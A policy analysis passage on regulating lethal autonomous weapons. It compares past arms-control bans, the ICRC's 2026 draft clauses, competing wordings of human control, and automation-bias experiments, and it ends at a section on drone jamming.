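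Complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Scharre and Lamberth classify three of their cases as regulating use: the rules on submarines, on land mines before the 1997 ban, and on incendiary weapons. Two failed and the third had mixed success. Complicated rules have lasted mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Only two parties had to agree to those rules, which covered what they built or deployed in peacetime.

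Fear of retaliation in kind seems to have mattered much more than whether an agreement was legally binding. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own.

### What this means for military AI

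Scharre and Lamberth think that states cannot realistically ban all military AI but might agree to limit particular uses. Civilian companies develop much of the technology, so a ban would need a very large number of actors to cooperate, and attempts to stop its spread would probably fail. Scharre and Lamberth also consider "no AI" far too vague a rule, and compare it to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology. Armed forces do not yet know how valuable many uses of AI will be, so they are reluctant to give any up, although it is easier to renounce a weapon before an army depends on it.

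Software creates a further difficulty because a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that does not. Inspectors could examine the code, but the owner could update it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest three ways around this. States could restrict physical features that outsiders can observe, such as by banning all small armed drones, whether or not a person steers them. They could regulate how autonomous systems behave in view of other states, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel. Or they could control the specialised chips used to train advanced AI.

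Events since 2022 have weakened some of these options. Both armies in Ukraine now use small armed drones routinely, so the framework implies that a complete ban on them would probably fail because of their military value. Chip controls work best against very large AI models, but the targeting software in some Russian drones can run on a consumer computer. Rules on observable behaviour have been less affected, though they apply only where another state is close enough to watch.

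### Do the factors predict anything?

Scharre and Lamberth drew their factors from the same historical record that the factors are meant to explain, so we should expect the factors to fit the cases. They also built on two earlier models, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who had also studied past attempts at arms control. The agreement between the three models is therefore weaker support than it looks.

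"Horribleness" is the hardest factor to test because nobody measures it separately from the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. The main evidence that states find poison especially horrible is that they banned it, so explaining the ban by poison's horribleness is circular.

Military value is almost as hard to assess. Scharre and Lamberth say that blinding lasers would undoubtedly have some, while Loke (2018), in *Beyond the Ban*, a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation, rates their value as low. If Loke is right, low military value largely explains why the 1995 ban on these lasers succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth must explain its success partly by the ban's narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

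The classification of cases also depends partly on judgment. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban on use in their table, but in their text they treat limits on bombing as restrictions that failed because they permitted some uses and not others. They count the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as complete bans, while acknowledging that the definitions in both hide complicated exceptions. All three unwritten understandings in the table count as successes, perhaps because one that nobody kept would leave no record.

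The framework gives its factors no weights, so it can help compare rules but cannot produce a probability that a particular treaty will hold. Other things being equal, a rule that two states can observe from their own territory should be more durable than one that needs 128 states to trust each other's software. The slow progress in Geneva is only weak evidence for the framework, because it is consistent with almost any account of diplomacy. The claim about reciprocity has the best support, because Morrow tested it on a large set of wars and not just on well-known treaties.

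### A kind of weapon or a way of using force

Someone has to decide what a rule is about before asking whether states could keep it. Moyes (2020), who works with the British organisation Article 36, argues in *Autonomy in weapons systems* that the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" encourages diplomats to assume they are dealing with one distinct category of weapon. If the subject is a category of weapon, the obvious question is whether to prohibit it, and the talks become an argument over which objects belong to it.

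Moyes starts instead from the process by which a sensor reading triggers a strike without a person evaluating it. People control this process by understanding how it works and by setting the "envelope" of time and space in which it runs. A rule could then limit which sensor patterns count as a target, changes to that target description during an attack, the number of strikes, or the area and duration of the weapon's search.

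If the law covers a category of weapon, lawyers will argue about whether that category includes the loitering munition described earlier, which searches for missile launchers for three hours. A law that covers the process clearly includes the munition, so the argument is about whether three hours is too long over that particular area.

In a policy note by Moyes, Article 36 (2019) turned this idea into a structure for a treaty. The treaty would cover every system that works in this way, and would prohibit those that use sensors to identify people as targets and those too complex for anyone to control meaningfully. The second prohibition could cover a weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning, if the commander does not know which features will trigger a strike. For all other systems, users would have to understand the system and limit the area and duration of its use. Article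 36 (2020) claimed that every definition states had used in Geneva, however narrow, fell within the proposed treaty's scope. Article 36 (2024) still supported a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations.

How diplomats conceive of the subject makes some rules easier to write than others, but it does not determine what form the rules take. Article 36's own proposal includes two prohibitions within a process-based definition, and states have regulated the use of incendiary weapons, which they define as a category. The process view also has limits. Export rules still need a list of objects, because a customs officer can stop a drone or a guidance module at a border but not a three-hour search. The envelope describes how one user controls one system, but it covers little of what happens when two such systems, each within its own limits, encounter each other.

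### The same drone in two situations

Suppose a factory makes a small drone with a camera, an explosive charge and software that can recognise people and vehicles. In one case, an armed group buys several hundred of them from a smuggler and plans to attack a crowded market. In the other, two rival states each keep a swarm of the same drones near a disputed border, and one swarm drifts across it.

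| Question | Armed group obtains the drones | Two states' swarms meet |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct produces the harm? | The group, its suppliers and smugglers, perhaps a state sponsor | Both armed forces, and the developers who programmed the swarms' responses |
| At which stage can somebody interrupt it? | Mainly transfer, before the group has the drones | Deployment and use, before the first shot |
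| Do they gain from shared restraint? | The group does not; supplier states often do | Both do, unless one of them wants a war |
| Can others see a breach in time? | Rarely, because drones and their parts are ordinary goods | Partly, because each can track the other's drones but not read their software |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would help a little against the armed group, because armies that complied would have no stocks for it to steal or buy. But the group would not be a party to the treaty, and Kallenborn's *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, published by Brookings, says these weapons are simple enough to make as a classroom project. It also says that a ban would still leave the problems of terrorist access and exports to states outside the ban. At the border, the same ban might not apply at all, since swarms set to attack each other or military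 vehicles are not targeting people. A ban on all armed swarms would cover them, but each state would have to give up a weapon it values and trust that the other could not restore the swarming software overnight.

An export rule suits the armed group better, because it applies to suppliers, who often have a licence or a business to lose. It can delay the group but probably not stop it. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the effectiveness of such controls depends on how hard the weapon is to build without outside help. Controls on nuclear technology have therefore worked much better than missile controls, which were also meant to slow the spread of uncrewed aircraft. A group that buys hobby drones and copies targeting software may not need a weapons exporter at all. An export rule comes too late for the two states, because both already have swarms.

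Requiring a person to approve every strike would not stop the group from attacking the market, because its own members can give the approval. Human control protects civilians only if the person in control wants to spare them. At the border, an officer might realise that the other swarm has strayed when the software registers an intruder. But if he has only a few seconds, he may accept whatever the machine recommends, and each state may suspect the other of having switched off the approval step. Limits on where the swarms may operate, which Article 36 treats as part of human control, seem more useful here because the other side can see whether they are being followed.

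Confidence-building measures are probably the best of the four options for two governments that want to avoid a war, but they offer almost no protection against people who intend to attack a market. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels, inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A version for drones might set a minimum distance from the border and require a recognisable warning before a swarm opens fire. Neither state would have to reveal its code, and each would soon notice if the other came too close. Such an agreement would not stop a government that had decided to attack, and a software update could change a swarm's behaviour without warning.

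The answers differ because the people in these two situations have different reasons to obey rules. The two governments fear each other's retaliation and would both lose from an accidental war, whereas the armed group wants the harm to happen. A small change in the situation can therefore change the answer. For example, if a government supplies the group, other states can threaten that government with sanctions or retaliation, which makes an export rule considerably stronger.

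### Combining measures, and what it costs

None of these measures deals with both situations, so it makes sense to consider using several. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes limits on weapons, limits on their use, export controls and confidence-building measures as "complementary rather than exclusive". Loke similarly argues for combining bans with regulation, which campaigners and governments often treat as alternatives. Loke expects that states will probably accept only a narrow ban, which would implicitly permit everything that falls just short of its definition, and would therefore add rules of responsibility for states, companies and individual researchers. Human Rights Watch proposes a single treaty containing a general duty to keep meaningful human control, specific prohibitions and further obligations. Zając's *Beyond Deadlock* (2022) is less hopeful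 about a general ban and prefers several narrower measures that respect military needs and could attract wide support.

The objection is that many partial measures can still leave gaps. An armed group could build a drone from commercial parts. A ban addressed to states might not apply to the group, an export rule that lists finished weapons might not cover the parts, and the group could ignore a requirement for human control. A government might also sign the easiest measure and use it as an excuse to reject the others. Negotiations take time and staff, and small foreign ministries cannot send experts to every forum. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 meetings of the leading military powers on arms control between 1868 and 1938, with modest results.

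Project Ploughshares notes that weaker agreements came before all six of the landmark treaties it examined, so a modest first step need not prevent a stronger treaty. The study can't establish whether modest steps usually lead to stronger treaties, because it started from concluded treaties and left out weak agreements that were never followed by stronger ones.

How much separate negotiations strain diplomats' time also depends on who has to take part. Two neighbours can negotiate a border agreement through their own officers, and the main suppliers can coordinate export rules among themselves, without waiting for all 128 parties in Geneva. But a ban and a human control requirement compete for the same delegates and the same few weeks of meetings, which is a good practical reason to negotiate them as parts of one text.

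## When does a ban work, and what should it cover?

Negotiators who want a ban have to decide first which weapons it covers. Some proposals cover every autonomous weapon. Others cover only weapons that target people, weapons whose effects the user cannot predict or control, or weapons outside a limit on size, number or range.

### Four possible lines

| Prohibition | What decides whether a weapon is banned | Risks it addresses | Risks it misses |
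|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | Whether software selects and engages the target | Most of them, including clashes between two states' machines | Groups that ignore treaties; target lists that software draws up and an officer approves |
| Weapons that target people | Whether the target profile represents a person | Unlawful attacks on people, machines deciding to kill, massacres by swarms, repression | Strikes on vehicles and buildings with people inside; escalation between states |
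| Unpredictable weapons | Whether the user can foresee and limit the effects | Mistaken attacks and some accidental clashes | Deliberate killing with a weapon that works as intended |
| Very small weapons | Weight or explosive charge | Mass killing by cheap swarms | Anything that larger autonomous weapons do |

A ban on all autonomous weapons is the simplest in principle, but it would include ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) favoured a comprehensive ban but thought states might reasonably exempt systems that protect human life by firing only at incoming munitions. At that time the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted to prohibit the development, production and use of all autonomous weapons. It has since narrowed its demand, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous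 Weapons Threat* (2026), the campaign and two of its members ask for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

A ban on weapons that target people would address the moral objection most directly. But it would probably not have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike if that drone was searching for fuel tanks and petrol stations.

Predictability depends on the place as well as the weapon. A loitering munition that behaves predictably over open sea may not do so in a town. Usually only the state that owns the weapon has the test results, so it would be deciding whether its own weapon is predictable enough. A ban on unpredictable weapons also would not stop a ruler from using a reliable one to kill protesters.

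The idea of a size limit came up in late 2019, when a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met in Boston. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for a ban, describes the discussion in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The group considered allowing autonomous weapons only above a minimum weight and explosive charge. This would permit a robotic tank but forbid a weapon the size of a toy, because somebody could make such small weapons by the million. Russell estimates that a quadcopter carrying three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, which makes the idea easier for them to accept.

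The precedent for banning weapons below a certain weight is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams and still roughly holds. A 400-gram limit would not cover the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone about the size of a dinner plate that carries roughly 1.4 kg of explosive, so a limit for drones would have to be much higher. Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to develop. He also worried that by agreeing to it, governments would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

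Limits on the number or range of drones seem weaker. If a treaty capped how many drones one operator may launch, twenty operators could launch at once. Attackers could get around a range limit by driving the drones to a city in a lorry.

### The two-tier approach and the Red Cross proposals

Many governments support a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of all others. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting those with an unacceptable risk of breaking the law of war, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, stressed that the organisation does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

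The latest wording is in the ICRC's August 2026 comments on the experts' draft report. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, urged governments not to weaken it, and proposed two more clauses.

The draft already covers unpredictable weapons. Paragraph 32 keeps the December 2025 text's prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Paragraph 39(c) adds that the weapon must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wants to keep both, but its December 2025 position paper goes further. It calls for a prohibition on any weapon whose user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what it will do, whether because of the weapon's design or the way it is used. The requirement to explain matters for machine learning because a commander may know from long testing roughly what a system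 will hit without being able to say why.

The first new clause, numbered 35 bis, would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons against people "in all circumstances". It has several parts:

- The ban covers weapons "designed or used" in this way. An army could not escape it by buying a drone for use against vehicles and then setting it to look for soldiers.
- It applies to a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty.
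- It also applies if the target profile "otherwise represents" a person, which would include a face, a uniform or a pattern of body heat.
- It mentions development and use, but not stockpiling or transfer.

The ICRC gives three reasons for this clause. It doubts that such weapons could be used in any realistic battle without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It expects that police and other security forces would also use the weapons for law enforcement, where the law permits force only as a last resort. And it fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

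The second new clause, 36(b) bis, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. The chair's text of December 2025 included a version of this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. The restriction would close a gap in the clause on people. Suppose an army trains a drone to recognise motorcycles because enemy soldiers ride them. The army could argue that the target profile represents an object, even though every successful strike kills a rider. A motorcycle is not military by nature, so the second clause would prohibit the attack. The clause would also have covered the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

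The position paper lists more restrictions for weapons that remain legal. Militaries would have to limit each weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, and they could use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Otherwise it would need an effective mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The rule about civilians is the most demanding, because it would keep autonomous weapons out of almost every town, even when the targets are tanks. But two rival navies could obey every restriction and still start a war by accident.

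Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also criticizes the lack of a ban on anti-personnel systems, though it supports the experts' text as a starting point. After the November review conference, the ICRC again called for both prohibitions, Anews reported.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, in a protocol to the CCW, before any army had used them in battle. They gave up little military value, since armies could still use dazzling lasers. The line was clear because it depended on purpose, covering laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Scharre and Lamberth think that bans on new weapons are more likely to last if they refer to what a weapon is for, since nobody can predict the technical details. China, Russia and the United States all joined. The ban has held, but no country has yet faced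 a threat that only a blinding laser could meet.

The ICRC concludes from this case, and from the 1868 declaration, that the most successful bans came before the weapons reached the battlefield. Acting early clearly helps, because no army has to give up something it relies on, but it is not enough. In 1899 governments agreed on rules for weapons dropped from balloons, and these did not prevent the bombing of cities once aircraft proved militarily useful. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers, because Sauer already considered them more militarily relevant in 2016 and Russia has since used them, if the Ukrainian evidence on Zaporizhzhia is right.

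Submarine warfare shows that a clear rule with many supporters can still fail. In the 1930s Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States accepted that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first bringing its crew to safety. But submarines were valuable because they could cut off an enemy's supplies while staying hidden. A captain who surfaced to give a warning exposed his boat to gunfire and gave away its position. Scharre and Lamberth found that states held back at first, then expanded their attacks once they discovered how hard the rule was to follow. In the Second World War, Germany and the United States sank merchant ships without warning.

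Scharre and Lamberth suggest that banning submarines might have worked better than restricting their use. That is doubtful, because weaker navies had few other ways to threaten stronger ones. Restrictions on drones face a similar problem today. If an army switches to autonomous targeting because the enemy is jamming its radio links, a rule that requires contact with an operator until the strike would take away the weapon's main advantage.

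### Mines and cluster munitions

Governments tried to regulate anti-personnel mines before they banned them. A CCW protocol of 1980 proved too weak, and a stricter version in 1996 required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states still found this insufficient, and 122 signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. These mines are a cheap way to slow infantry and protect a long border, but they seldom decide a war. Armies could also keep anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The scope of the ban is fairly clear because it depends on whether a mine is designed to explode when a person touches it or comes near it.

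The Ottawa Treaty had 166 parties in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the following year's monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

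Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. They are useful against dispersed troops or vehicles, but many submunitions fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. The 2008 convention bans cluster munitions but exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Under the ICRC's definition, a submunition that finds its own target is an autonomous weapon. Governments therefore exempted some weapons partly because they select targets, having judged them less harmful than submunitions that explode wherever they land. A ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit these exempted weapons too.

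The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 parties. Human Rights Watch (2026), reporting on the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, says there has been no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a party, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The parties' record is impressive, but countries that expect to need a weapon are less likely to join. Lithuania, which borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, did join but later became the first country to withdraw. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, the Kyiv Independent reported.

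### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Five European states have since left the mine ban as well. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine.

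Leaving the Ottawa Convention was easy. A state has to notify the UN Secretary-General and wait six months, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025, citing the deteriorating security situation. Its president, Alexander Stubb, said the country would stockpile mines but not use them in peacetime, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises the plan's scale. Lithuania intends to buy and produce mines.

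Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends. President Zelenskyy signed a law against the treaty in July 2025. The foreign ministry argued that the treaty limits Ukraine's right to self-defence, and that there had been no Russian aggression when Ukraine joined (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful.

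Only about 3 percent of the parties left, and Global Rift counts 162 that remain. But a ban matters most for countries that might otherwise use the weapon, and several of those left. Fear of Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, since Norway also borders Russia and is still a party. Even so, they fit the idea that states observe limits mainly when their enemies do. If Russia rejected a ban on autonomous weapons, the ban would probably come under similar pressure, and sooner, because these weapons can do more for an army than mines can.

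### Objections to a ban

A ban on weapons that target people would not affect missile defences, which partly answers the objection that a ban would deprive armies of useful defences. In an AFP interview reprinted in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel said that the risks are relatively limited when a warship's defences fire at fast missiles with identifiable signatures on the high seas. The ICRC also says that earlier bans did not stop armies from developing anti-vehicle mines or anti-equipment lasers.

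The reply is less convincing for defence against infantry. A small country that expects an invasion might want autonomous drones that attack soldiers for much the same reason that Finland wants mines. Supporters of a ban can answer that piloted drones and weapons aimed at tanks would provide most of the defence it needs. That may be true, but heavy jamming makes piloted drones less reliable, so a ban would probably weaken the country's defence somewhat.

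Critics also say that a ban binds only scrupulous governments. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. But Work added, as Sauer reports, that this restraint might not last if an authoritarian rival acted differently. Even the ICRC accepts that mines have not been eliminated, partly because military powers will not give them up before their potential enemies do.

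A treaty could respond to this problem by making the obligation reciprocal. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas, they declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. The mine ban allows no reservations, which made its moral message stronger but meant that Finland and Poland had to comply fully or leave. A reciprocal ban on autonomous weapons might survive a crisis better. But its members would want to keep the weapons ready in case the other side cheated, so it could prevent use but not get rid of stockpiles. It would also offer little protection to people who cannot retaliate. Syria's government used poison gas against its own population without fear of a response in kind.

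A harder objection to answer is Sauer's point that full autonomy may eventually depend on a software switch, so the same drone could be legal one day and illegal the next. Drafters can partly address this by prohibiting a purpose or use instead of a technology. The 1899 Hague rules banned gas-filled projectiles but did not mention canisters, which Germany used to release gas in the First World War. A ban that named one kind of targeting software would invite similar evasion. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" avoids this because the clause applies to any method of recognising a person.

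This produces a stable legal line, but other states still cannot see whether anyone has crossed it, especially if an army encrypts its drones' software. A physical limit such as Russell's is much easier to check but covers only small weapons. Governments therefore have to choose between a ban that covers the conduct they object to and one whose violations they can easily detect.

### States that do not sign

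A ban can also affect governments that never join it. Global Rift says that even the major powers outside the mine ban largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. According to UN News (2025), 18 countries have stopped producing cluster munitions, and one of them, Argentina, is not a party to the convention. The National (2026) reports that Israel, which is also not a party, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

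Some of this restraint has not lasted. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). In December 2025 the United States lifted a Biden-era ban on the use of anti-personnel mines by its own forces, according to the Russian regional outlet 72news.ru (*Финляндия официально вышла из Оттавской конвенции по минам*). It is also hard to know how much the treaties contributed to the earlier restraint, because a government that does not need a weapon can give it up for many reasons, including cost.

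The four precedents suggest that a ban is most likely to influence a government that has not joined it if that government can do the same military job another way and does not expect to fight an enemy that uses the weapon. It also helps if the government depends on the ban's members for trade, weapons or alliances, and if those members would notice a breach. Russia's war in Ukraine meets hardly any of these conditions, so a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably change little there. It could have more effect on a country at peace that buys its drones from treaty members and is still deciding which kinds to order. Even then, a government that used a banned weapon could claim that an operator had picked the target, and other states would need evidence from the drone itself to disprove this.

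## What can a requirement of human control achieve?

Governments at the Geneva talks broadly agree that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what those people must do and when. Most proposals are less strict than the simplest rule, which would require a person to approve each target before the weapon strikes it. That rule would amount to a ban, because an autonomous weapon by definition selects its targets without further human intervention.

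### Three wordings and one attack

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Group of Governmental Experts has settled on a combination, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat such phrases as expressions of the same concern. They see the real disagreement as being over how and when people should exercise control.

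A single attack makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over farmland with two villages to search for one type of missile launcher for three hours. After an hour, jamming cuts the radio link. An hour later, a launcher parks beside a farmhouse, and the munition finds it.

| Wording | What the user must do | The three-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Understand what triggers the weapon, and limit its area and time so that the results are foreseeable | Probably too long; the army would have to shorten it or keep the munition away from the villages |
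| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judge that the use of force is lawful, at a point that suits the weapon and the mission | Probably acceptable, if the commander had good reason at launch to expect only lawful strikes |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Anticipate and control the effects, mainly through limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes | Open to dispute; a timer and a fixed perimeter might be enough |

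International humanitarian law applies whichever wording governments choose, so a commander who expected excessive civilian harm could not lawfully launch the munition. The choice of wording matters in the more common case where he doesn't know what will happen in the third hour.

Under "meaningful human control", the commander would have to know a good deal before launch. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of such control. He should know which shapes or heat signatures the munition takes for a launcher, though he would not need to read its code. But nobody has fixed how much understanding is "meaningful", and an army could argue that its munition's three-hour search qualifies. The American phrase is more flexible, because the amount of judgment can vary with the mission and the commander can exercise all of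 it before launch.

Governments have not settled whether "context-appropriate" control may end at launch. In 2025 the chair of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group's December 2025 draft suggests that they can, because most of the measures it lists are limits that a user sets in advance. The draft also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves, so a munition with a timer and no radio link would meet this condition. At the United Nations meeting in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

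The legal force of the phrase has changed too. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 draft prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft says only that such control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. By then, the chair had moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move implies that the phrase adds to existing law, which Türkiye denied in September.

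### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the operator's task

Because users of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that they need a combination of three kinds of control. A concrete rule for each might read as follows:

- Controls on the weapon's use: the munition may attack only this type of launcher, within five kilometres of a given point, and must disarm itself after 20 minutes.
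- Controls on the environment: the army may launch it only over an area that a reconnaissance flight has found empty of civilians within the past hour.
- Controls through human-machine interaction: an operator must see a picture of the object before the strike and have at least 30 seconds to stop the attack.

The first two rules take effect before launch and limit the munition even if nobody is watching it. The third needs a working radio link and an operator with time to think. The kinds of control can partly replace one another. Over open sea, where there are few civilians, an army could reasonably use less supervision than in a town. In the example above, it could keep the three-hour search if it excluded the farmland around the villages and had a reliable link.

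Boulanin and colleagues say that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires. They advise governments to write rules about what people must do rather than rely on technical fixes, which go out of date. That advice has held up fairly well, because a 20-minute limit means the same for new models as for old ones, even though targeting software has changed a great deal since 2020.

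Controls on the environment are probably the hardest to guarantee. An army can order civilians to leave an area, but some will stay, and others may come back to feed their animals. A reconnaissance flight shows only who was visible at that moment. In its August 2026 comments on the experts' draft, the ICRC praised four of the draft's measures on human judgement and control as practical guidance for operations. Such measures still depend on commanders being honest about what they know of the area.

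### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A rule that only requires a person to approve a strike assumes that the person would catch a mistake. Research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt this.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

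Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25 percent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more than no training would. However, the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

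Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often deference leads to error.

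A later experiment comes closer to measuring such errors. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. For the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft themselves, they estimated that 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of the cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. The rate must have been higher among people who started with the right answer, since those who were already wrong could not be misled.

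The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice rounds correct against 52 percent for the public, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the cadets had also volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did.

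Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. Outside the experiment, a good test record may be weak evidence of how a system will perform on a new battlefield, as Colijn and Podar warned.

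People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is close to the estimated total of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. The USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is a better example. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

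The two experiments share a test, two researchers and some of their participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither experiment put anyone under the pressure of a real attack or examined whether operators overlook dangers that the software fails to flag.

Even so, these results probably make an approval rule look better than it would be in practice. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who only approves targets sees the machine's answer first and may have no other evidence. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, the person who approves its choices may catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

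Workload adds to the problem. American units using Maven have matched, with only 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven is a decision-support system, but workload limits the time for each decision in any approval step. An officer who approves a hundred targets in four hours has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

A more useful rule would specify what approval involves. It could require the operator to look at the sensor image and record their own identification before seeing the software's answer. Commanders could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises to find out who notices. Such checks take time, and the December 2025 draft requires none of them specifically. Under the draft, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Careful operators would also make little difference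 if their superiors ordered them to accept every recommendation above a certain confidence score. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this risk from automation bias because it comes from the organisation and not from the individual.

### Jamming and speed

A remotely piloted drone usually needs one radio signal to send video to the operator and another to receive commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. The drone can then abort the attack, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or search for a target by itself.

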